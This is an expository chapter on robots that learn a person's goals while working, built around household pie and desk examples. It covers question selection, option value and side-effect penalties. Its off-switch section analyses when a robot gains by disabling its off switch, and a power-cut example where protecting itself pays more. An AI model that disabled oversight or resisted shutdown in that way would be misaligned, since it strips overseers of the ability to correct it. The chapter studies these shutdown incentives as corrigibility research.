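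De Peuter and Kaski's assistant offers advice of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person remains free to choose any action. Each choice is evidence about what the person wants and about their biases, because someone may reject good advice after misunderstanding the problem. The assistant treats both as unknown and maintains a belief over each. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge earlier work showing that observations can't always separate a person's biases from their reward.

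Unlike the alternating robot, the planner has to account for how the assistant's belief will change. The assistant learns more from offering advice that people with different goals would react to very differently. The planner repeatedly draws one possible reward function and one possible set of biases from the assistant's current belief, simulates the interaction as if these were the true ones, and uses the results to estimate the value of each piece of advice. The simulations branch according to how the person reacts, and each branch records what the assistant would believe after that reaction.

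De Peuter and Kaski tested the method with simulated people on two problems, planning a day trip and managing a stock of products with unpredictable demand. The advising assistant produced significantly higher total rewards than systems that first elicit the reward function and then take over the decisions. This supports learning during the job, but the comparison is confounded because the advising assistant also left the final decision to a person, who could reject its mistakes. De Peuter and Kaski note that an automated system that is uncertain about the reward has to be more risk-averse than an adviser, because nobody will stop it from making a bad decision. A hybrid that could also act directly did better than advice alone but lost some safety guarantees.

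### Which reruns recover the plan

A defender of two-phase learning could point out that the designer can rerun both phases for every pie, or every time something new happens. Some of these reruns do as well as assistance, and others lose just as much as before.

A robot could run both phases once per evening. If Alice wants a different pie each time, it earns at most 5 every evening, compared with 9 for the assistant. If her taste never changes and the robot remembers it, the robot earns 5 on the first evening and 10 on each later one, when it can make the crust early and has no need to ask. Over thirty evenings, it earns 295 and the assistant earns 299. Running the phases again each day spreads the first evening's shortfall of 4 over many later evenings but doesn't reduce it.

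Now suppose the robot reruns its learning phase during the evening, as often as the designer likes, and always plans on its current belief. It earns 9 if a learning phase falls after Alice comes home and before the filling goes in. The robot adds the filling as soon as the crust is ready, so Alice has to arrive while it is still making the crust. If the probability of this is 0.2, the robot earns 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3.3, or about 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by waiting for her before doing anything. Rerunning the learning phase beats waiting only if the probability exceeds about 0.29. More frequent reruns don't help while Alice is out, because each one leaves the robot's belief evenly split.

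The same kind of rerun works perfectly when Alice is making a pie or a soup in front of the robot. The robot first plans to do the dishes, because 1 is more than 0.5. After Alice takes the flour, the rerun raises the robot's belief in pie to 0.8 and it fetches the tin, as the assistant does. This works because Alice will provide the evidence whatever the robot does, and doing the dishes doesn't prevent it from helping her later.

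If clearing the dishes kept the robot busy until she had finished cooking, the rerun would fail here too. An assistant would wait to see what she takes first. Half the time she would take the flour, and the robot would fetch the tin for an expected reward of 2. Otherwise it would do the dishes for a reward of 1, so waiting has an expected reward of 1.5. The robot that plans on its current belief calculates no gain from waiting, so it starts on the dishes and earns 1.

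So a rerun on the current belief recovers the full plan when the full plan would also take every step that the rerun takes before new evidence arrives. Making the crust meets this condition, but putting in the filling or doing a chore that the robot can't interrupt does not.

A designer can also recover the 9 by splitting the task into making a crust, which needs no learning, and filling it, which begins with a question to Alice. Each part is an ordinary two-phase problem, and together they reproduce the assistant's plan. But the designer has done the planning by noticing that the crust must be made before Alice gets home, while the choice of filling can wait until then. If Alice's three options were an apple pie, a cherry pie and a fruit crumble, which has no crust, this split would be wrong, and someone would have to find a better one before the robot could start.

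The last possibility is to rerun, at each step, a planner that starts from the current belief and considers what Alice might say later and what the robot would do in response. This planner earns 9 on the first evening, whether it runs once or every minute. The system is no longer two-phase, because learning and acting belong to the same plan. Rerunning such a planner at every step is one way to carry out assistance.

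## Which questions are worth asking, and when

In the pie problem, the robot has one useful question and one good moment to ask it. In a household, a robot could ask thousands of questions, each taking a little of the owner's time. It therefore needs a way to compare possible questions with each other and with continuing to work without asking.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question is the gain in expected reward from learning the answer before choosing, before the robot subtracts the cost of asking. Write b for the robot's belief, b_c for its belief after answer c, and V(π, b) for the expected total reward of policy π under belief b. Then

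VOI(q | b) = Σ_c P(c | q, b) × max_π V(π, b_c) − max_π V(π, b)

The sum lets the robot choose a separate policy for each answer. The subtracted term is the best the robot can do with one policy for all answers.

Suppose Alice is at home and the crust is ready. With the earlier payoffs, guessing the filling earns 3.3 and using a filling she has named earns 10, so her answer adds 6.7. The robot should ask if interrupting her reduces the payoff by less than that. If she is on a work call and an interruption would reduce it by 8, the robot should guess.

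Less informative questions are worth less. If the robot asks "Is it apple?", a yes leads to a pie worth 10, while a no leaves it to guess between two fillings, which is worth 5 on average. The overall average is 6.7, so the question is worth 3.3. If a noisy fan makes the robot mishear one in five answers to the open question, acting on what it hears earns 8 on average, and the answer is worth 4.7.

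As long as the robot's model of the person is right, the value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer. It is zero when no answer would change what the robot does. If there are only cherries in the house and the robot has to bake now, learning Alice's favorite filling has no value, however little the robot knows about her taste.

A robot that loses nothing by asking questions therefore has no reason to stop. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) addresses this when training a conversational program to answer a teacher's questions. The program earns +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it receives a penalty for each clarifying question, which represents the teacher's patience. Before the penalty, a clarification that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 percent increases the expected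 reward by 0.6. If the teacher's question is so hard that clarification only raises the chance from 10 to 15 percent, the increase is 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2, the program should ask in the first case but not in the second.

### Three rules for choosing a question

The *information rule* picks the question whose answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ the most. It maximizes

H(b) − Σ_c P(c | q, b) × H(b_c), where H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

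H is the entropy of the belief, measured in bits. It is 0 if the robot is certain and log₂ n if n possibilities are equally likely.

Under the *decision rule*, the robot picks the question q that maximizes VOI(q | b) − cost(q), which is how much the answer would improve the choice it is about to make, minus the cost of asking. It asks only if this difference is positive.

The *total-reward rule* doesn't score questions separately. It treats a question as one more action in the robot's decision problem and picks whatever leads to the highest total reward over the episode:

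V*(s, b) = max { max_a [ r̄_b(s, a) + γ E V*(s′, b′) ], max_q [ −cost(q) + γ Σ_c P(c | q, b) V*(s, b_c) ] }

Here r̄_b is the reward averaged over the belief, s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and the formula assumes that the world does not change while the person answers. An optimal assistant follows this rule.

Suppose the robot doesn't know which of three fillings Alice wants today, or which of sixteen colors she would choose if she ever repainted the house. Her answer about the paint would remove 4 bits of uncertainty and her answer about the filling only 1.6, so a robot following the information rule asks about paint. If the robot's only job is to bake, the paint question has no value, and under the decision rule it asks about the filling.

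Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) ran a similar comparison by computer in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. Their agent knows how the world works but is uncertain about its operator's rewards, and it can ask what the operator would do in any state, including states it may never reach. One method, Active Sampling, asks about the state where the agent is most uncertain which action the operator would choose. It resembles the information rule but measures uncertainty about actions instead of θ.

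The other method, Expected Myopic Gain, comes from *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010). For each possible answer to a question, it finds the policy that would be best after that answer and calculates how much better that policy would do than the current one under the updated belief. The question's value of information is the average of these gains over all answers. "Myopic" means the method treats the next question as the last.

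The first test was a grid of 21 by 21 squares with two hidden spots, each giving off either reward or penalty. There were 2,500 possible reward functions, and a program simulated the operator. Cohn and colleagues measured how much reward the agent lost by following its own policy instead of the operator's. When the discount factor was 0.2, so that only the next few steps mattered, Active Sampling did about as well as random questions, and Expected Myopic Gain did much better because its questions were about squares near the start. At 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead by the fourth question. At 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead again because its questions focused on the area around the goal, where the agent would spend nearly all its time.

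Expected Myopic Gain takes more computation than Active Sampling because it has to work out a new policy for every possible answer. In a simulated driving task, Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster. It found better questions than Expected Myopic Gain when there were less than about three seconds to choose, but worse ones when there was more time. A hybrid that used Active Sampling to rank the candidates and Expected Myopic Gain to evaluate the best of them matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

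All these rules need a prior that the designer trusts. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, uses a worst-case criterion instead. The agent may change only features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted, and it chooses its questions to minimize its maximum regret, the most it could lose compared with the best plan the user would have allowed.

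Suppose a robot can fetch flour in three ways. Moving a baby gate is worth 10, rolling up a rug is worth 8, and going through the garden, which needs no permission, is worth 5. The robot can ask one question. If it asks about the gate and the answer is no, it takes the garden route, and its regret is 3 if the rug would have been fine. If it asks about the rug and the answer is no, it also takes the garden route, and its regret is 5 if the gate would have been fine. It therefore asks about the gate, which limits its regret to 3. It never asks about a vase that is on none of these routes, because the answer wouldn't change which route it takes.

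### Follow-up questions and when to stop

The decision rule ignores what the robot could ask next, so the robot may ask too few questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed this for preference elicitation, which means drawing out a person's preferences through questions. The paper improved on a method by Chajewska, Koller and Parr that always asked the single question with the highest value of information.

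In his model, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The system can either ask a question or make a decision. A question leaves the utility function as it is but changes the system's belief P, and costs c(q). A decision d ends the process and earns its expected utility, EU(d, P). The best achievable value is

V*(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V*(P_r) ] }

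where P_r is the belief after response r. The system needs no separate rule about how many questions to ask. It stops when making the best decision now is worth more than asking the best question and carrying on.

The questions in his experiments are *standard gambles*. The system asks whether the user would prefer a guaranteed outcome, such as a cherry pie, to a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. If she prefers the pie when l is 0.7, its utility to her is at least 0.7, unless she has made a mistake. The model allows for such mistakes.

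Boutilier's example of the decision rule's failure has seven outcomes. The first six form a circle. The user assigns two neighboring outcomes utilities between 0.9 and 1, and the other four utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighboring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user prefers. For each pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision always produces the seventh outcome, which has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

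Without any questions, the safe decision is worth 0.75 on average and each of the others 0.35. Suppose the system asks about outcome 2 and finds that the user loves it. Her pair must be 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. The decision for outcomes 1 and 2 gives her outcome 2 half the time, worth 0.95, and otherwise outcome 1, which is worth 0.5 on average because she may or may not love it. That decision is therefore worth 0.725 on average, so the safe decision is still better. If she doesn't love outcome 2, four pairs remain and the safe decision is much better. No answer to any one question changes the decision, so the decision rule gives every question a value of zero, and the system makes the safe decision without asking anything.

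A system that plans ahead can work out that, after the first question, one more would settle the matter if she loves outcome 2, and two more would if she doesn't. It then makes a decision worth 0.95. After subtracting 0.02 per question, as Boutilier does, the plan is worth about 0.90, ignoring discounting and the 3 percent error rate he assumed.

Such plans were difficult to find, so Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of the calculation took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 desktop computer. After that, the system could choose its next step in a few hundredths of a second. He reported that it generally asked few questions, but that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose. He called the results preliminary, and they are better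 evidence that the problem has this structure than that his method solves it.

Boutilier's system asks all its questions before making its one decision, so it is a two-phase system. Planning a whole series of questions and choosing when to stop asking therefore doesn't require assistance.

### Questions about things that may never happen

The decision rule also ignores the option of asking the same question later. Shah and his co-authors call the behavior this option allows *relevance-aware active learning*. On TalkRL, Shah described a household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function as it starts up. It asks what time she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable, but later asks what color she would paint her house, and then where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars.

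Each answer would tell the robot something about θ. Shah said a person wouldn't ask the last two questions because the situations they concern probably won't come up. But the module that plans and acts predicts which situations will come up, and a separate learning module doesn't have those predictions. A robot with a single module can leave out the aliens for now and ask about them later if it learns they are about to land.

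Suppose the robot could ask its owner about 20 matters, each with a probability of 0.05 of coming up. If a matter comes up, knowing her preference is worth 6 more than guessing. Being asked a question is worth −1 to her.

| Plan | Expected number of questions | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everything at the start | 20 | 20 × (0.05 × 6 − 1) = −14 |
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about a matter when it comes up | 1 | 20 × 0.05 × (6 − 1) = 5 |

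The plan that asks everything gives the robot the most accurate belief about θ and leaves the owner worst off.

Shah's example is a fair criticism of a robot that follows the information rule, but a learning phase doesn't have to follow that rule. Boutilier had already pointed out that if an outcome can't occur in a given situation, its utility has no bearing on the decision. A designer can estimate how likely each matter is to come up and pass these estimates to the learning module. In the table, that would raise a two-phase robot from −14 to 0. It couldn't reach 5, because the plan that achieves 5 requires the robot to ask a question after starting work.

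The value of waiting to ask depends on whether the owner can answer later. Suppose a matter comes up with probability p, and the owner is reachable then with probability u. Asking at the start gains 6p − 1, and waiting gains 5pu. If p and u are both 0.5, asking at the start gains 2 and waiting gains 1.25. If p is 0.5 and the owner is always reachable, waiting gains 2.5. At p = 0.05, asking at the start loses 0.7, so waiting is better however hard she is to reach.

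### Questions that people can answer

So far, asking any question has carried the same penalty, but in practice some questions are much harder to answer than others. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) object to methods that pick the question whose answer the robot is least able to predict, because these methods ignore how easily the person can answer it.

The information rule can take this into account if its formula is written in another, mathematically equivalent way:

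information gain = H(answer) − Σ_θ b(θ) × H(answer | θ)

The first term, H(answer), is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The subtracted term is how unsure it would still be if it knew what she wanted, which is large when she finds the options hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot shows Alice two videos of itself wiping the table, and the videos are equally good whatever θ is. The robot can't predict her choice, so H(answer) is 1 bit. But she would be picking at random, so the subtracted term is also 1 bit and the gain is 0. If the robot instead asks her to choose between an apple pie and a cherry pie, and she is equally likely to want either, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is the full bit.

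The mug from the first kitchen example falls in between. The robot's uncertainty about which mug the owner will take is 0.97 bits. Even if it knew her taste, 0.68 bits would remain on average, because coffee drinkers sometimes take small cups and tea drinkers sometimes take large mugs. Seeing which mug she takes therefore gives the robot about 0.3 bits of information about her taste.

*Asking Easy Questions* builds on earlier findings that difficult questions from robots can frustrate users and that people want a way to express uncertainty. Its method includes an "About Equal" answer and a point at which the robot stops asking. But the method is still designed to learn the reward function, so it can ask easy questions about details that are irrelevant to the robot's task, such as house paint. The online method by Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh goes further by considering how an answer would affect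 the robot's behavior. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), from a robot-learning laboratory at MIT, continues this line of research with targeted preference questions for underspecified rewards, meaning those the available evidence doesn't determine.

A robot can also ask directly about its plans. Cohn and Singh, in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, studied questions with exactly k possible answers, especially *decision queries*, which ask the user to pick her preferred decision from k options. Decision queries are worth focusing on because any question with k answers leaves the robot with at most k different policies, one for each answer. The robot could instead show the user those policies and let her choose. If she chooses correctly, the result is at least as good for her as the policy the robot would have inferred from her answer. Decision queries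 also ask only about things that at least one of the robot's plans involves.

### Asking while the work goes on

Once a robot can ask during the job, it also has to consider what it will be doing when the answer arrives. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, modeled an operator who is busy with other things and replies after a random delay. Their agent chooses a question q together with a policy π to follow until the reply comes. The value of the pair has three parts:

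Q(s, q, π) = −cost(q) + R_q(s, π) + Σ_s′ T_q(s′ | s, π) Σ_b′ P_q(b′ | b) V*(s′, b′)

R_q is the expected reward the agent collects while it waits. T_q is the probability that it will be in state s′ when the reply arrives, discounted for the delay, and P_q is the probability that the reply will change its belief to b′. V* is the value of acting on that belief from that state.

Suppose the robot messages Alice at the office to ask which filling she wants. Her reply is worth 6.7 if the robot makes the crust while it waits, but nothing if it puts in apple. A robot that chose its question without considering its next hour of work would value her reply the same in both cases.

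The method needs the best plan for every belief that a reply could produce, which takes a lot of computation. Cohn and colleagues reduced this computation by grouping similar beliefs. They proved that if two reward functions never differ by more than ε, the best achievable total rewards under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 1. The method is still myopic. It plans each question as if it were the last, then plans again when the reply arrives.

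*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) provides evidence about timing from a simulated task in which a system can, at each point, recommend a paper or ask a teacher for feedback. It compared an algorithm that plans when to ask with naive algorithms that explored for fixed periods, set at 50, 100 and 200. All the algorithms found the most relevant conference and recommended it about three times as often as a system that behaved at random. The planning algorithm had the highest average total reward, with later rewards discounted. Better timing is a likely reason, since the naive algorithms also found the right conference. But the planning algorithm also chose which teacher to ask, which may explain some of its lead.

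Some mistakes are so harmful that asking is worthwhile even if the robot is fairly sure of itself. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) observe that most reinforcement learning algorithms with guarantees on their total reward depend on the agent being able to recover from every error. They drop that assumption and let the agent ask for help. They prove that in their setting any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also has sublinear regret, meaning that its average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero over time. So asking for help to stay safe doesn't have to reduce average reward in the long run, although the result is of little help in judging a single evening in which every interruption counts.

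### What fits into a separate learning phase

Suppose a new robot asks its owner questions on the first day and then works without asking any more. It can still calculate the value of each answer, choose questions she can answer easily, and stop when the next one isn't worth her time. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, assume this order of events, in which the robot asks a question with k possible responses and receives the reply before it plans.

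How much the robot gives up by asking in advance depends on how well it can predict which matters will come up. In a variant of the earlier example, four of the 20 matters come up with probability 0.5 and the other 16 still have a probability of 0.05. Asking about everything on the first day loses 3.2. A well-designed interview covers only the four likely matters and gains 8. Asking about each matter when it comes up gains 14 if the owner is always reachable.

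If the owner is reachable only half the time, the robot's best plan is to ask about the four likely matters on the first day, and about any of the others if they come up when she is there to answer. This gains 10, only 2 more than the interview alone. The more predictable the work and the harder the owner is to reach, the less the robot loses by asking all its questions first.

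## Why an assistant that expects to learn keeps options open

The pie robot held back the filling because it couldn't take cherries out of a pie once they were in, and because Alice would soon be home to say what she wanted. The same reasoning applies to any step a robot can't undo. *Option value* is the extra worth of an action that leaves later choices open until the robot knows more. An assistant that accounts for option value looks cautious, even though its objective needn't include caution. The caution follows from assumptions about what it doesn't know and what it will learn, and disappears when one of those assumptions fails.

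### The desk in the spare room

Suppose Alice has asked the robot to clear out the spare room, which contains an old desk. The robot believes with probability 0.7 that she doesn't want the desk. Throwing it out is worth 10 to her if she doesn't want it and −10 if she does. Leaving it is worth 0. The robot can ask her tonight, at a penalty of 1.

Throwing the desk out now has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The robot should ask first, because it then throws the desk out only when she doesn't want it, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

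This depends on the robot being uncertain. If p is the probability that Alice doesn't want the desk, throwing it out now is worth 20p − 10 and asking her is worth 10p − 1. At p = 0.9 both are worth 8, and above that the robot throws the desk out without asking. Below 0.1, asking has a negative value, so the robot leaves the desk alone without asking.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. If no answer can ever come, throwing the desk out has an expected reward of 4 and leaving it has 0, so the robot throws it out despite a 30 percent chance of a serious mistake. This is mean-reward planning, and it is the right decision under that belief. The robot has more reason to wait when an answer is more likely. Suppose Alice replies tonight with probability q, and the robot throws the desk out if she doesn't. Sending the message then has an expected reward of 6q + 3(1 − q), which is more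 than 4 when q is above one third.

The robot has reason to ask first only if the action is also hard to reverse. Suppose it can carry the desk to the garage, which clears the room just as well. Alice will notice the next day and say so if she wants it back, and returning it has a reward of −2. Moving the desk then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, compared with 6 for asking, so the robot moves it at once.

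### Irreversible decisions in economics

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn more later about what each use is worth. They showed that the planner should be slower to develop than a comparison of average benefits suggests, even if indifferent to risk. Claude Henry similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. He called this the irreversibility effect.

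Arrow and Fisher named the missing amount *quasi-option value*. For the desk, it is 3. Keeping the desk until Alice answers is worth 7, before subtracting the reward lost by asking. Keeping it for a day and then deciding without an answer is worth 4, because the robot would throw the desk out anyway.

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the prospect of learning can favor either a flexible choice or a committed one, and he gave conditions for each. With just two choices, his condition depends on the advantage of flexibility, D(b), which is the best expected reward still available under belief b after the flexible choice, minus the best available after the committed one. Learning may change the robot's belief, but the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief. If D is a convex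 function of the belief, its average over the later beliefs is at least as high as its present value, so the prospect of learning favors flexibility. If D is concave, the prospect of learning favors commitment. If it is neither, the result depends on the particular evidence.

For the desk, D is 0 at the present belief, because a robot that will learn nothing would eventually throw the desk out anyway. After Alice answers, D is 10 if she wants the desk and 0 if she doesn't, which averages 3. A robot that expects to learn her answer therefore has a reason to keep the desk.

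Now suppose Alice needs a desk for her office and is equally likely to want a tall one or a low one. The robot has one of each, worth 10 to her if it is the right one and 0 if it isn't. It also has an adjustable desk, worth 9 either way, which costs 2 to store until she moves in. If she will never say what she wants, the robot should keep the adjustable desk, for 9 − 2 = 7, because guessing between the plain desks is worth 5 on average. But if she will say before she moves in, the robot can give her the right plain desk for 10, and storing the adjustable one would reduce this to 8. So a robot that expects an answer should give the adjustable desk away, even though it can't get it back, because that desk was only a hedge against not knowing. An assistant keeps open the options that an answer might lead it to use, and it can let the others go.

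### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that she can press the switch. A person who knows U and chooses well lets the robot continue when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

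Let G be the expected gain, which is the probability that U is positive times its average size when it is. Let L be the expected loss, calculated the same way for negative values. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the person prevents every loss. The robot's incentive to leave its switch working is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(L, G)

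With the desk, G is 7 and L is 3, so Δ = min(3, 7) = 3. This is the difference between the 7 from asking, before the charge for the question, and the 4 from acting now. Deducting the charge of 1 leaves the same advantage of 2 as before. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that the value of information is never negative, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is above or below zero.

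The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. Suppose a power cut stops the robot three times in ten, whatever the desk is worth to Alice. A robot that leaves itself exposed earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, less than the 4 it would earn by protecting itself. Alice would also stop the robot three times in ten, but only when she wants the desk, which is why deferring to her is worth 7. A two-phase robot can't make this distinction because it plans on the average reward of 4, so it treats anyone who stops it as making a mistake that reduces the reward by 4.

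People also press switches by mistake. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e − 1 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the incentive as

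Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any choice she makes that overrides the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch worked at random. The term before it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U.

### When the person will name the goal later

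The desk and the off switch each involve a single decision. In a delayed specification game, the robot has to act for some time before the person states the reward. Alexander Turner and his co-authors prove in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* that the expected reward of any way of spending this time has two parts:

E[ Σ_(i<t) γ^i r̄(s_i) + γ^t V̄*(s_t) ]

Here t is the time when the person states the reward, and r̄ is the average reward function. V̄*(s) is the total reward the robot could get from state s if it knew the true θ, averaged over the possible values of θ. The sum is the reward the robot earns while it waits. The other term measures how well placed it will be to do whatever the person turns out to want. If the person never states the reward, that term shrinks to zero and the best the robot can do is maximize the average reward, as in the desk example.

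The calculation becomes simpler if the person has the same probability p of stating the reward at every step. The robot can then treat the time before the statement as an ordinary decision problem with a known reward:

r̄(s_i) − (p / (1 − p)) × [ V̄*(state after i steps of doing nothing) − V̄*(s_i) ]

The discount factor in this problem is (1 − p)γ, so the future counts for less. The expression in brackets is the loss in the robot's ability to serve the person later, compared with having done nothing. This loss penalizes the robot for causing side effects, even without a separate rule about them.

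Suppose that clear floor space gives a reward of 1 a day if Alice doesn't want the desk, that a missing desk gives −1 a day if she does, and that γ is 0.9. The average reward for an empty room is 0.4 a day. If Alice speaks while the desk is there, the robot has a 0.7 probability of getting 9 by throwing it out, and otherwise gets 0, so the average is 6.3. If the desk is already gone when she speaks, the average is 4. The penalty for having thrown it out is 2.3 × p/(1 − p) a day, where p is the chance that Alice speaks on a given day. If p is 5 percent, the penalty is 0.12, less than the 0.4 gain, so the robot throws the desk out. It should keep the desk if p is above about 15 percent.

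Turner and his co-authors used this criterion to grade an existing method, attainable utility preservation. This method rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that the method produces cautious behavior even when the other goals are randomly generated. In the test, an agent with the penalty and an agent without it moved around small grids, and each received a new reward function at step 10 of 20. In a grid with a box that could be pushed irreversibly into a corner, the agent with the penalty scored higher for 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In a grid where the hazard was bumping into a pacing person, it scored higher for only 493, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. The test supports the criterion more than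 the method, since the researchers did not derive attainable utility preservation as a solution to the game.

They also warn that an agent more capable of pursuing goals isn't always better for the people around it, since it may stop them from correcting it. Their game rules this out by assuming that the robot's actions can't affect when the person speaks.

### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

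Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reached a similar penalty from a different starting point, the observation that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterward in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't later put flowers in it. Their agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete a possible future task. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the environment, with every state equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs N steps to reach that state, the task contributes γ^N to the extra reward, so a state it can no longer reach contributes nothing.

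A common alternative is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette has already lost that reward, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. In a grid where the agent had to push a box out of its way, an agent with this reward pushed the box into a corner, as did an agent with no extra reward. The future-task agent took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still move it.

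In a simulated sushi restaurant, the future-task reward led the agent to take a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because an eaten dish rules out any future task that involves it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent only for future tasks that a copy that does nothing could also complete. In the deterministic case, each task then contributes the smaller of the agent's and the copy's values of γ^N, so saving the sushi earns nothing. With this change, the agent left the dish alone and still avoided the side effects in the other grids. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

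The penalty in the delayed specification game also compares the agent with doing nothing, but here the comparison doesn't change which plan is best. The outcome of doing nothing doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting its value changes every plan's score by the same amount. A robot that solved the game with every reward function equally likely would still have reason to take the sushi. An assistant can avoid this if its belief reflects what people usually want. If it believes Alice probably wants the customer to have dinner, it loses expected reward by taking the dish, even without a comparison to doing nothing. However, someone has to supply that belief, while Krakovna and colleagues' method requires only a list of states and a default course of action.

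### Adding caution to a two-phase robot

A designer can also make a two-phase robot cautious by changing how it plans. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that she has tested only on grass and dirt, then sends it somewhere with lava. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score because she never thought about it. The robot in the paper treats the function as evidence about what she meant, assuming that the functions she writes are likely to produce good behavior in the places she had in mind. Any score for lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt, so the robot is left with a wide range of possible scores for lava.

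The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its belief and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, instead of planning with the average over its belief. In simulated grids where lava appeared only on the test maps, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward function literally. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to choose a low-risk policy, including comparing each state with some reference features.

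Worst-case planning needs a reference point. In the desk example, leaving the desk scores 0 and throwing it out scores 10 or −10, so a worst-case planner leaves it. If we instead score throwing it out as 0 whether or not Alice wants it, leaving it scores 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Her preferences haven't changed, and the expected rewards of the two choices still differ by 4, but the worst-case planner now throws the desk out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features of the training environment worked best in their tests. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

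With leaving the desk as the reference point, we can compare the designs directly:

| Situation | Average-reward planner | Worst-case planner | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.7, Alice can answer | Throws it out: 4 | Leaves it: 0 | Asks: 6 |
| Belief 0.7, no answer possible | Throws it out: 4 | Leaves it: 0 | Throws it out: 4 |
| Belief 0.95, Alice can answer | Throws it out: 9 | Leaves it: 0 | Throws it out: 9 |

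The worst-case planner doesn't ask Alice even if it has the option. If she wants the desk, asking leaves the robot at −1, which is below the 0 it gets by doing nothing. Risk aversion makes the robot avoid a possible loss without giving it a reason to find out whether the loss would actually happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same planner that avoids lava would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a similar aim of building an agent that carries out plans with large effects but pauses to get more information about the reward when it would otherwise destroy option value.

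Worst-case planning has an advantage if the designer doesn't trust the robot's probabilities. In the table, the planner uses only the fact that both cases are possible, not the probability of 0.7. A designer who suspects that the probability should be 0.4 might reasonably accept the lost reward in exchange for a robot that leaves the desk alone.

### When the belief is sharp and wrong

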